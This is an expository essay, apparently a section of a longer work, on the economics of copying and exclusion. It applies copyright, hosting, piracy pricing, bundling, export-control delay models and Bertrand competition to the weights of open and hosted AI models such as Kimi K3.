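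Contractual protection is uncertain even against a known party. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the terms of a lyrics website, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. ProCD's victory also did not protect it from competitors who compiled their own listings, and the price of CD directories fell steeply. A licence for open-weight models would have the same gap as ProCD's licence if copyright does not cover the weights.

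### Why hosting keeps the file and copy protection does not

An owner who can physically keep people out may not need the law. Mackaay calls such exclusion a de facto property right because it gives the owner much the same control as a legal one.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Modern encryption is very hard to break without the key, so attackers usually try to steal the key or to reach the file while it is unlocked. Broadcast television was once a standard example of a public good, but Econlib's *Public Goods* points out that cable companies scramble their signals so that nonsubscribers cannot easily watch.

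Copy protection is weaker because, as Doctorow pointed out, the customer has to hold both the locked film and the key, or the film will not play. The manufacturer can hide the key in a chip, but a determined customer has as long as necessary to get it out.

The same is true of a model that a customer runs locally. The processor cannot multiply encrypted weights in the ordinary way, so the machine has to decrypt them first. Some recent processors can do this in a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. This makes the weights harder to extract, but the key is still somewhere in the customer's hardware.

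Hosting avoids this because the model runs on the owner's machines and users receive only its answers, so the owner doesn't have to give them the weights or a key.

Whether this protects the good depends on what the customer is paying for. A streaming service also keeps its files, but a customer who watches a film has to receive the whole film, and can record it. A model's answers contain only a small part of what makes it valuable. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while a fairly long answer takes up perhaps four kilobytes. A customer would need about 390 million such answers to receive as much data as the file contains, and still would not have the weights. (Enough answers can help to train another model, so hosting protects the file better than it protects the abilities.)

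A telephone directory falls somewhere in between. If ProCD had hosted its database and answered one query at a time, Zeidenberg could still have collected the listings by requesting each one. At one query a second, collecting all 90 million would have taken almost three years. A limit on queries would have made this impractical, and ProCD would not have needed to win a lawsuit.

Hosting requires the owner to supply processors for every use, and some customers will not send confidential data to someone else's machines. If a hospital insists on running the model itself, the owner loses the sale, and the lost revenue counts toward *E*, as the cost of the guards does. Hosting also does not stop employees or intruders who can reach the file from copying it.

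The table compares the seven instruments, with legal terms as they generally apply in the United States.

| Instrument | What it prevents | Whom it stops | How long it lasts | What remains after a copy gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Making, using or selling an invention | Everyone in the country, including independent inventors | 20 years from application | The full legal right, since the invention was already public |
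| Copyright | Copying, distributing or adapting a work | Everyone except independent creators | 70 years after the author's death, or usually 95 years from publication for company works | The full legal right, but against people who may be hard to find |
| Trade secrecy | Theft and breach of confidence | Insiders, thieves and those who knowingly receive the secret | Until the secret is generally known | A claim against whoever leaked it |
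| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | Only the parties | As long as they agree | A claim against the party that broke it |
| Encryption | Reading the file | Anyone without the key | Until someone gets the key or breaks the cipher | Nothing, if the copy is unlocked |
| Copy protection | Copying by customers | Customers who cannot break it | Until one person extracts a copy | Nothing |
| Hosting | Possession of the file | Customers, but not insiders or intruders | As long as the owner keeps the file safe | Nothing that affects the copy |

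An owner can combine several legal and technical controls, each covering a different group of people. The developer of a hosted model can bind its customers by contract and its staff by trade secrecy, and use encryption to keep outsiders from reading the stored weights. If it publishes the weights, it immediately loses the protection of hosting, encryption and trade secrecy in the weights. It still has copyright, contract and any patents, but enforcing them requires finding the violator in a country whose courts will act.

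## The view that price and convenience do more than policing

Many of the people a seller could sue for copying might have bought from it instead. Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve, which runs the download shop Steam, has argued that sellers lose these customers mainly through bad service. "Piracy is almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem," he told the student newspaper The Cambridge Student in 2011, according to MCV's *Illicit file sharing 'a service problem and not a pricing problem'*. He imagined a pirate who supplies a game to any home computer in the world at any hour, while the lawful seller releases it in some countries three months late and only in physical shops. Price aside, the pirate then offers the better product.

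Newell's main evidence was Russia. In a talk that GeekWire transcribed, he recalled warnings that Russians would pirate everything Valve sold there. Russia went on to become Valve's second-largest market in continental Europe, after Germany. He added that the people who gave the warnings took six months to produce a Russian version of their own games. Valve's sales show that many Russians would pay, but Newell gave no figures for how many kept pirating games. Steam also restricted buyers as well as offering them convenience. One reader of the transcript complained of having to install it to play Valve's Portal 2, even after buying the game on disc.

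Valve's experiments suggest that price strongly affects how many people buy a game. When the company varied the price of one game without announcing it, revenue stayed the same, so halving the price must have doubled the number of buyers. Since another download costs Valve almost nothing, it could have had twice as many paying players at no loss. A well-publicised 75 percent discount raised revenue 40-fold, which implies about 160 times as many copies sold. Newell admitted that Valve did not understand why the two results were so different.

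Daniel Ek, a co-founder of the music streaming service Spotify, made a similar case to students at Stanford. In Stanford eCorner's *Product Innovations Can Reduce Piracy* (2012), he says that nobody can ever stop piracy but that most people want easy access. He gave the example of the television series Game of Thrones, which took a year to reach him in Europe. To watch it lawfully sooner, he had to disguise his location, pay for a subscription and buy a device to relay the signal. Getting it from the file-sharing site Pirate Bay took three minutes. Ek was less dismissive of price than Newell, and granted that more people will take something if it is free. Spotify let people listen without paying, so it competed with pirates on price as well as service.

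### The user's choice as an inequality

Economists often treat the copy as a competing product. In the models that Belleflamme and Peitz (2010), in *Digital Piracy*, review, a user weighs the quality and price of the original against the quality of the copy and the cost of getting it. If we add the trouble of lawful access, which was Newell's and Ek's complaint, the user chooses the lawful version when:

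*v* − *p* − *h* ≥ *av* − *k* − *e*

Here *v* is what the good is worth to the user, *p* is its price and *h* is the trouble of getting it lawfully, measured in money. On the other side, *a* is the quality of the copy relative to the original, *k* is the trouble of copying and *e* is the expected penalty, the chance of a fine multiplied by its size.

Suppose a game is worth $10 to a user, sells for $6 and takes $1 worth of trouble to buy. A copy is 90 percent as good, takes $3 worth of trouble to get and carries an expected penalty of $1. Buying leaves the user 10 − 6 − 1 = $3 better off, and copying leaves the user 9 − 3 − 1 = $5 better off, so copying is the better choice. If the seller cuts the price to $3.50, buying leaves the user $5.50 better off and becomes the better choice.

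Rearranging the inequality gives the highest price at which this user still buys:

*p* ≤ (1 − *a*)*v* + *k* + *e* − *h*

With these numbers it is $4. The seller is therefore $2 away from winning the customer, and can close the gap in several ways.

| What changes | Now | Needed to win the user |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6 | $4 |
| Trouble of copying | $3 | $5 |
| Expected penalty | $1 | $3 |
| Relative quality of the copy | 0.9 | 0.7 |
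| Trouble of lawful access | $1 | Removing all of it closes only half the gap |

Newell and a record company's lawyer could both accept this inequality. What they disagree about is which term is cheapest to change.

A price cut costs the seller $2 on every sale, including sales to people who would have paid $6. Better service is mostly a fixed cost, since the same improvements can serve one customer or a million. If the fine is $1,000, raising the expected penalty from $1 to $3 means catching three copiers in every thousand instead of one. The higher penalty also has little effect if users don't notice it, and Belleflamme and Peitz write that users see the penalties as very remote. The cheapest change may differ between goods. *Operational Decision-making Around Movie Piracy & Theatrical Release* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of film-going in which cheaper tickets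 did little to increase lawful viewing, while better cinemas could offset the effect of good pirated copies.

Copy protection can affect the choice between buying and pirating in several ways at once, and some of them favor piracy. Every paying customer has to put up with the lock, while people who download an unlocked copy do not. Belleflamme and Peitz note that protected songs from Apple's iTunes shop would not play on some other companies' devices. Pirated versions would, so in that respect they were better than the originals.

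The quality of a copy relative to the original matters most to the customers who value the work most. If a copy is 10 percent worse, a fan who values the work at $30 gives up $3 of quality by copying, while someone who values it at $10 gives up only $1, so fans have the most reason to buy. If copy protection makes the original worse to use, so that a copy is 10 percent better, the same fan gains $3 of quality by copying, and the seller's best customers are the ones with the most reason to stop buying.

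### When a seller should leave copying alone

In *Information Rules* (1999), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian advise sellers to maximise the value of their intellectual property, "not to protect it for the sake of protection". Maximising value and protecting the property can call for different prices. Belleflamme (2011) set Shapiro and Varian's sentence as a topic for discussion in *IP Management*.

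Suppose that 100 users are like the one above and that another 200 find copying twice as much trouble, so that *k* is $6 for them and they will pay up to $7. At $4 the seller wins all 300 users and earns $1,200. At $7 it sells only to the 200 and earns $1,400, while the other 100 copy. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping the piracy rate low would choose $4, and the company would earn $200 less.

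Belleflamme and Peitz call the first strategy deterrence and the second accommodation. Either one usually leaves the seller worse off than if nobody could copy. In this example, without copying, the seller could charge all 300 users $9 and earn $2,700.

Some copying costs the seller nothing. A user who values a $6 game at $5 will not buy it, but gains 50 cents by copying it if copying costs $4.50. Raising the expected penalty by $1 would stop the copying without producing a sale. The number of pirated copies therefore overstates lost sales. A seller who tries to eliminate all piracy spends part of that money stopping people who would not have bought the game anyway.

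### Earning money from goods that people copy

Sellers can also change what they sell, for example through versioning, which means offering the same information in several forms so that customers sort themselves by what they will pay. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* gives the example of Yahoo, which showed share prices free after a twenty-minute delay and charged $9.95 a month for live ones. Live prices are also less vulnerable to copying, because they lose much of their value by the time somebody passes them on.

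The cheap version competes with the expensive one. Suppose a trader would pay up to $50 a month for live prices and $5 for delayed ones, while a hobbyist would pay up to $8 and $4. If the seller offers delayed prices at $4, the trader could buy those and come out $1 ahead. To prevent this, the seller has to charge $49 for live prices, but still earns $53 from the two customers, compared with $50 from the trader alone.

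Bundling means selling several goods for one price. In Varian's example, Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay the reverse. If the seller prices the programs separately, it earns the most by charging $100 for each, which brings in $400. But both customers value the pair at $220, so selling the programs together brings in $440.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Bundling Information Goods*, showed that the gain from bundling grows with the size of the bundle when copies cost nothing. Suppose listeners value each song at anything from nothing to $1, with every value equally likely and tastes for different songs unrelated. The best price for a single song is 50 cents. Half the listeners buy, so 100 songs sold separately earn $25 per listener. In a bundle of 100, each listener's likes and dislikes mostly cancel out, and nearly everyone values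 the whole at close to $50. A price of $44 attracts about 98 percent of listeners and earns $43 per listener.

More people get the music, but the average listener's gain after paying falls from $12.50 to about $6. The advantage also shrinks when the same people like all the songs, or when each copy costs something to supply.

Bundling helps against piracy because a subscriber pays nothing extra for the next song, so pirating it saves no money. But someone who has not subscribed can still compare the price of a subscription with that of a pirated collection. Bakos and Brynjolfsson assume that buyers cannot profitably resell the goods, so their result on bundling depends on some exclusion already being in place.

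A third method is to charge more for an original that people will copy. The economist Stan Liebowitz called this indirect appropriability. Varian (2005), in *Copying and Copyright*, imagines 100 people who would each pay $20 for a CD to play at home and $9 for a second copy to play in the car. If the seller lets each buyer make one copy, it can charge $29 and earn $2,900 instead of $2,000.

Liebowitz (1985), in *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, applied the idea to photocopied journals. Publishers worried about photocopying, and Liebowitz (1981), in *The Impact of Reprography on the Copyright System*, an earlier study for the Canadian government, quotes one publisher's president blaming it for the closure of two journals. But Liebowitz found that many more journals had started than closed. Most of the copying took place in libraries, and publishers had begun charging libraries more than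 individual subscribers soon after photocopiers became popular there. The price difference was largest for the journals that people copied most.

Publishers had to charge libraries and individuals different prices. Suppose nine individuals value a journal at $20 each, and a library values it at $270 because its readers copy so many articles. A single price of $20 earns $200, and a single price of $270 earns $270 but loses all nine individuals. Charging the individuals $20 each and the library $270 earns $450.

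Liebowitz (2005) complained in *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy* that other economists had ignored the method's narrow limits. First, whoever bought the original must get back at least part of the value of the copies. Second, either all buyers must make roughly the same number of copies, or the seller must be able to charge heavy copiers more. A library can meet the first condition because its budget loosely reflects what its readers want. Someone who shares a song with anonymous strangers gets nothing back from them, so has no reason to pay more for it.

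Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 similarly requires certain large companies to make a separate agreement. Like libraries, these companies each serve many users from one copy, and they collect money from those users.

### Why sellers still want copying to be difficult

Rights holders reply that a lawful service competes better when free copies are harder to get. The inequality supports them, because each extra dollar of trouble or expected penalty for copying lets the seller charge a dollar more without losing the user. Varian draws the same conclusion from a model of people who share purchases, and says that sellers therefore benefit from stronger enforcement and from technology that makes copying harder.

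In the opposite case, where perfect copies are available at no trouble or risk, *a* is 1 and both *k* and *e* are zero. The highest price the seller can charge is then −*h*, so the seller would have to pay people to put up with any inconvenience unless it offered something the copy lacked.

Spotify did not have to compete under those conditions. Within a year of its 2008 launch, its home country, Sweden, passed a law that let copyright holders obtain a court order to identify file-sharers. Belleflamme and Peitz cite an estimate that Swedish internet traffic fell by a third on the day the law took effect. Spotify's CEO, Daniel Ek, told Metro US that only a better product than piracy would work in the long term (*Spotify CEO Daniel Ek*). But he had conceded in 2010 that "laws can definitely help" (Faster Than Normal, *The Cabin in the Woods*).

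Enforcement might also work better against people who supply copies than against those who download them. Varian suggests that most people who share files gain little from it, so even a modest risk or inconvenience could make them stop. He admits that catching them is difficult and that punishing a few had not discouraged the rest.

Copyright law gives convenient services another advantage, which Newell's argument leaves out. It stops a competitor from openly running a shop as good as Steam and filling it with other companies' games without permission. Pirates have to work from sites that courts may close, which makes it easier for legal shops to offer better service.

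Convenience earns a model's owner less when competitors can offer it too, as they can with open-weight models. Most customers would rather pay for access to Kimi K3 than run it themselves, but every provider that offers the model can earn some of that money without having trained it. Moonshot, the developer, can claim a share only where its licence is enforceable. Good service can also win over only the people an owner wants as customers. It doesn't help the owner keep the model from people it wants to refuse.

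## The view that control can only buy time

An owner who cannot keep an AI model from certain people permanently may still keep it from them for two years, which might be long enough to prepare for when they get it. Sytsma (2026) builds an economic model of this position in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Counterproliferation here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from actors that cannot be trusted with them.

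Unlike the darknet argument, Sytsma's model doesn't depend on a leaked copy. After one developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper for others to reproduce. Even if a government guarded the original file perfectly, other people could still build models that do the same things.

### How falling costs wear down a control

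In Sytsma's model, each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. A criminal gang that expects to make $5 million by using a model to break into company networks will pay $4 million for the model, but not $100 million. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the authorities are willing to tolerate. Stopping the others takes more work, which may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, so a control can weaken even if nobody relaxes it.

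Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce, the cost halves every eight months, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay it. At first there are ten such actors, all approved. The authorities can either watch each unapproved actor separately, for $1 million a year each, or have cloud companies check who rents large numbers of processors, for $20 million a year plus $100,000 per unapproved actor.

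| Month | Cost to reproduce | Unapproved actors willing to pay | Yearly cost of watching each one | Yearly cost of checks by cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0 | $0 | $20 million |
| 8 | $50 million | 10 | $10 million | $21 million |
| 16 | $25 million | 30 | $30 million | $23 million |
| 24 | $12.5 million | 70 | $70 million | $27 million |
| 32 | $6.3 million | 150 | $150 million | $35 million |
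| 40 | $3.1 million | 310 | $310 million | $51 million |

With $50 million a year, the authorities can watch each actor separately until about month 21. Doubling the budget adds seven months, while switching to the cloud companies adds 19. This is why Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Such a method may look like a waste of money at first, since in the example it costs more for the first 13 months.

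Failure is not inevitable. If only 100 unapproved actors would ever want the capability, watching them all would never cost more than $100 million a year, which a government might be willing to pay indefinitely. Sytsma likewise finds that a control fails only if several conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence most of them.

### How many months a control buys

A separate calculation, which is not Sytsma's, gives a rough idea of the delay. Let *C* be the cost of a capability today, *H* the number of months in which the cost halves, and *V* what the capability is worth to some actor. The actor buys when the cost has fallen to *V*, which takes *H* × log₂(*C*/*V*) months. (The logarithm counts the halvings needed to get from *C* to *V*.) If a policy multiplies the cost by *m*, the wait becomes *H* × log₂(*mC*/*V*), and the difference is:

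delay = *H* × log₂(*m*)

If the cost halves every eight months, doubling it buys eight months and a tenfold rise buys about 27. A hundredfold rise buys only 53, because each further month takes a larger increase in cost than the last.

*C* and *V* drop out of the formula, so the delay is the same for a small gang and a large one, provided that neither would buy at today's price. The higher price does not delay an actor that would already pay it. For example, a state that values the capability at $1 billion will pay $200 million for it as readily as $100 million. Sytsma makes the related point that raising the cost changes decisions only for actors near the margin.

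Eight months is a reasonable guess for *H*, though perhaps slightly long. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a halving about every seven months.

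A policy can also try to lengthen *H*. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI processors doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. If developers could keep every algorithmic advance secret, outsiders would benefit only from better hardware, and their costs would halve every two years. A tenfold rise in cost would then delay outsiders by more than six years instead of less than two.

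Leading developers such as OpenAI already publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019. But complete secrecy is unrealistic because staff change jobs and other people come up with the same ideas. British government mathematicians invented public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s, and American academics published their own version in 1976.

The formula also assumes that the actor has to train a model. If somebody publishes an equally capable one, the actor only has to download it and pay for the hardware to run it, and any remaining delay disappears. Falling costs also make theft more likely, because more companies have models worth stealing.

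### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which made the same argument about training data.

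The performance effect helps the developers with the most money to stay in front. An advance that lets a small laboratory train last year's best model usually lets the leader train a better one. If both train from scratch with the same methods and costs halve every eight months, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches each new capability 27 months later. Leaders have also been increasing their budgets faster than others, which lengthens the gap. (Followers who copy or distil do not have to wait so long.)

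The leader is therefore likely to have a dangerous capability first, and others will get it later. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". Late discovery shortens this period. If a developer takes ten months to discover that its model can help design a pathogen, only 17 of the 27 months are left. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly and to tell governments the results.

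A leading developer's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer now gains almost nothing by improving them. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually have models about as good as the leader's.

### What to do with the time

Sytsma advises using the time to develop safeguards and defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their own models for this. A developer whose model finds security flaws that no other model can has a chance to get them fixed before weaker models catch up. Governments may have to allow access to sensitive networks and may have to pay for the work, since developers may not do it unprompted. Some defences would be intrusive. For example, protecting people from manipulation by AI might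 involve monitoring their private messages.

A better model does not help much when attack is far easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

For harms like this, Sytsma's other recommendation, to control the inputs that turn a capability into harm, matters more. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs laboratory equipment and DNA. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on equipment and screening of customers' orders by companies that make DNA. The equipment complements the instructions, as processors complement model weights, and it is rival, so it can remain scarce after everyone has the instructions. It should also be easier to control. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export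 controls have historically fared far worse on digital goods than on physical ones.

Different kinds of harm need different inputs, and some need hardly any. A hacker can do a lot of damage with a model, a computer and an internet connection. Once the model is available, little else can be controlled, so the time gained through control has to go into fixing software.

Spending everything on defences could be a mistake if the technology spreads very fast. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps states build nuclear weapons secretly and technology that detects them. In its scenario with the most powerful AI, a crash programme to improve detection lowers the chance of undetected proliferation within ten years only from 76 percent to about 59 percent. At that speed, export controls, controls on model weights and efforts to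 reduce the demand for weapons do more good than better detectors. These results depend on the assumed rates of progress, but they suggest that efforts to slow the spread of a technology compete for money with the defences that are built in the time gained.

### Whether the right people wait

Withholding a model may delay defenders rather than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that it delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. A state agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program probably cannot do any of these, even though the agency may attack that program.

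In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and that ordinary defenders take about 1.43. Withholding the model would then give the adversaries an average head start of four and a half months. After a year, an adversary would have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 percent, so publishing the model would increase the defender's chances more. But it would increase the chances of amateur attackers most, because they have no other source, so Commey does not conclude that publishing is better.

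One compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives them a useful head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model is public. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *τ* the number of years before publication. If both rates are constant, the chance of success is:

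*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)

Suppose defenders take six months on average, the model is published after a year, and adversaries are as fast as in Commey's baseline. The defenders then succeed 64 percent of the time. Never publishing the model raises this only to 68 percent, while halving the defenders' average time to three months raises it to 80 percent. A government in this position would do better to help defenders work faster than to keep the model secret for longer.

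### When delay is worth little or backfires

If nobody uses a delay to prepare, its value depends on the kind of harm. A model that enables $1 billion of fraud each year does $2.25 billion less damage if it arrives 27 months later. One malicious holder may be enough to cause an engineered pandemic, so an unused delay mainly changes when it happens.

Restrictions can also encourage rivals to develop their own technology. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls on semiconductors can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining them with investment in domestic innovation. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

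Suppose a control doubles the cost of a capability, but rivals respond with research that halves it every six months instead of every eight.

| How far today's cost must fall before an actor buys | Wait without the control | Wait with the control |
|---|---|---|
| To a quarter | 16 months | 18 months |
| To an eighth | 24 months | 24 months |
| To a sixteenth | 32 months | 30 months |

The control still delays actors who could almost afford the capability, but the poorest actors get it sooner than they would have without the control. They get it sooner only if the rivals' research spreads to everyone else, as it would if the rivals published it.

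A different worry is that the first holder may never lose its lead. Another RAND report examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could become permanent. The leader would use its AI across the economy and reinvest the gains in better AI until rivals could not catch up. The think tank IFP recommends extending the American lead and investing in resilience. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises IFP's proposals, says the longer lead is meant "to buy more time to manage risks" and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Other countries may find it hard to tell a temporary lead from the start of a permanent one, and a country that fears a permanent lead has a strong reason to steal the model or rush to build its own.

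## Does competition push the price down to the cost of copying?

Moonshot and the other companies that host Kimi K3 all sell access to the same model, but only Moonshot paid to train it. Economic theory predicts that the price in such a market will fall to the cost of supplying one more unit. If that is right, whoever paid for the first copy recovers none of that money once others can supply copies too.

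### How two sellers undercut each other

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell downloads of the same game. Each download costs the shop $1 to supply, and 1,000 customers a month buy from whichever shop is cheaper. Both shops start at $20 and share the customers. Then B cuts its price to $19 and wins them all, A cuts to $18, and they keep undercutting each other.

| Lowest price | Who sells | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
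|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Both | $9,500 | $9,500 |
| $19 | B | $0 | $18,000 |
| $18 | A | $17,000 | $0 |
| $10 | A | $9,000 | $0 |
| $2 | A | $1,000 | $0 |
| $1.01 | B | $0 | $10 |
| $1 | Both | $0 | $0 |

Shops stop cutting the price at $1, because a shop that charged more would lose its customers and one that charged less would lose money on each sale. Two sellers are enough for this to happen. Economists call it Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

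The cost of developing the game does not stop the price war. If A spent $100,000 on it, that money is gone whether or not A matches B's price, and a sale at any price above $1 is better than no sale.

A firm that foresees this may decide not to enter. *Pricing Information* (1998), the slides accompanying Shapiro and Varian's book *Information Rules*, advises an established seller to meet new competitors with low prices. The threat is credible because extra copies cost the seller so little. On this account, a market with high first-copy costs ends up with either one dominant firm or several firms selling different products. But the threat deters only competitors that would have to pay to produce a first copy, which a company hosting Kimi K3 doesn't have to do.

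Sellers who compete every month may also learn not to undercut each other. If B cuts its price to $19, it earns $18,000 once and then faces a price war, whereas keeping the price at $20 would earn it $9,500 every month, which adds up to more after two months. With seven shops sharing the customers, each earns only about $2,700 a month at $20, so it takes nearly seven months to earn more by keeping the price there, and one of the shops is more likely to undercut the others.

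### Why the first copy goes unpaid

Romer showed that the problem also arises outside price wars. In his example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, the firm has to double only its rival inputs, adding a second factory and another 100 workers, because both factories can use the same design.

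Let *A* be the nonrival input (the design), *X* the rival inputs and *Y*(*A*, *X*) the output. Price-taking competition pays each input its marginal product, which is the extra output from having slightly more of it. Because output is proportional to the rival inputs, paying them at this rate uses up everything the firm produces:

*Y*(*A*, *X*) = *X* · ∂*Y*/∂*X*

More design work also raises output, so the marginal product of the design, ∂*Y*/∂*A*, is greater than zero. Paying for the design as well would therefore cost more than the firm has:

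*Y*(*A*, *X*) < *A* · ∂*Y*/∂*A* + *X* · ∂*Y*/∂*X*

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 drives a year, and wages and the cost of the factory come to $4 million a year, or $40 a drive. At a price of $40, all the revenue goes to the workers and the factory's financiers, and the engineers who designed the drive get nothing. If the engineers cost $300,000, a price of $43 would cover that within a year. So the price has to be above marginal cost, but not necessarily by much. In Romer's growth model, firms charge more than their production cost, and new firms keep entering until the markup just covers the cost of the designs.

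Arrow saw that a price above the cost of copying keeps some people from using the good. Suppose a finished program costs nothing to copy and five people value it at $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10. The seller earns most by charging $30, which brings in $90 from three buyers. The other two go without, and $30 of value is lost although serving them would have cost nothing. For a program that already exists, the efficient price is zero. But if the program cost $60 to write and the author expected a price of zero, nobody would write it, and the whole $150 of value would be lost.

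### Telephone directories and encyclopaedias

Telephone directories on CD-ROM came close to the textbook case. In 1986, according to *Pricing Information*, the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disk of its New York directory. ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance then entered the market, using Chinese workers paid $3.50 a day. Their disks started at about $200 each, and competition then forced the price down to marginal cost.

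The listings were facts, so one company's disk was much like another's. ProCD had spent more than $10 million to produce the first copy, but that did not keep the price up. It could have recovered the money with about 67,000 sales at its consumer price of roughly $150 a disk, but would have needed two million sales at $5 above the cost of each disk.

Encyclopaedias also lost most of their price, but they still sold for more than the cost of copying. A printed set of the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $1,600. In 1992 Microsoft bought Funk & Wagnalls, a lesser-known encyclopaedia, and turned it into Encarta. Britannica's sales fell by 83 percent between 1990 and 1996. Britannica cut the price of its online subscription from $2,000 a year to $120, and the price of its CD from $200 to between $70 and $125. Even $70 was many times the cost of pressing a disk. Some buyers evidently thought Britannica's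 text was worth more than Encarta's, whereas few people care who publishes the telephone numbers they look up.

### What keeps prices above marginal cost

A seller whose product differs from its competitors' can charge extra for it, up to what customers think the difference is worth. The slides therefore suggest that sellers of commodity information add something to it, as the online directory BigBook did with maps.

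Customers may also stay with a seller because leaving is expensive. If a company would have to spend $60,000 adapting its software to another AI model, and expects to buy 20 billion tokens (the pieces of words developers use to measure text), its current supplier can charge up to $3 more per million tokens than a rival before switching saves the company money. For a customer ten times as large with the same adaptation costs, the limit is only 30 cents. Switching costs protect a seller least with its biggest customers, unless those customers' adaptation costs grow with their use.

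Some switching costs build up through experience. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that gets better at adapting one developer's foundation model the more it uses it. When this learning is strong enough, the developer does best by charging little at first and making its money later, when the customer no longer wants to switch. A low price in a young market may therefore be an investment in keeping customers rather than a sign that competition has removed the developer's power over prices.

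Constant updating works because copying takes time. If competitors need three months to match each release and the seller issues a new one every four months, the seller has the best product to itself for three months out of every four. Developers of closed AI models are in roughly this position, since open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months.

Finally, a seller can undercut all its rivals only if it can supply the whole market. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, gives an example with three suppliers that can each make ten units of the same commodity. Their costs are $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and customers want 25 units at a price of $20. The two cheaper suppliers can make only 20 units between them, so the price stays high enough to bring in the third.

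| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Earnings above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

The price equals marginal cost here too, but it is the marginal cost of the most expensive supplier that the market needs. A and B have lower marginal costs and can use the difference to repay their fixed costs, while C cannot and may go bankrupt. This difference arises all the time with processors, but never with files alone, because one seller can supply the whole world with a file.

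### Can the first few copies repay the maker?

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reject the premise behind Romer's result. In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), they argue that an idea has economic value only when somebody knows it or some object contains it. A program, for example, has to be stored in a particular computer's memory, which takes time and resources. Copies are therefore slightly rival, and Boldrin and Levine write that "even a minuscule amount of rivalry can turn standard results upside down."

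In their model there are no patents or copyrights. The maker owns the first copy and sells it on a competitive market, and any buyer may use it or make more. Suppose that each copy can yield ten new ones in a week, and that six weeks from now a million people will pay $1 each. A week before that there are 100,000 copies, and each is worth $10 because its owner can turn it into ten. Working back in the same way, and ignoring interest, the first copy is worth $1 million today. If *P*₀ is the price of the first copy, somebody will make the good whenever:

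*F* ≤ *P*₀

So a maker who spent $800,000 makes a profit, even though anyone may make copies and the price of a copy falls by 90 percent every week.

Boldrin and Levine argue that the maker can still earn money however fast people can copy later, because only one copy exists in the initial period and impatient buyers will pay for early access to it. They expect studios to keep making films as long as the first run in cinemas covers the cost, and publishers to keep producing books as long as early hardback sales do. They add that cheaper copying often raises the maker's income. This can happen if lower prices bring in many more buyers, since halving the price and tripling the number of copies sold raises revenue by half.

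Boldrin and Levine's cinema example proves less than they suggest. A studio earns money from a first run because the audience has to enter a building to see the film and does not go home with a copy. This is exclusion at the door, much like the harbour tolls that paid for lighthouses. Their live music example depends on seats, which are rival.

The economist Danny Quah replied in *24/7 Competitive Innovation* (2002) that the result depends on how the model treats time. In the cases Boldrin and Levine concentrate on, copying a good competes with using it, and each round of copying takes a whole period. But people can use a digital file while copying it, at any hour. As the period gets shorter, the value of having the only copy falls.

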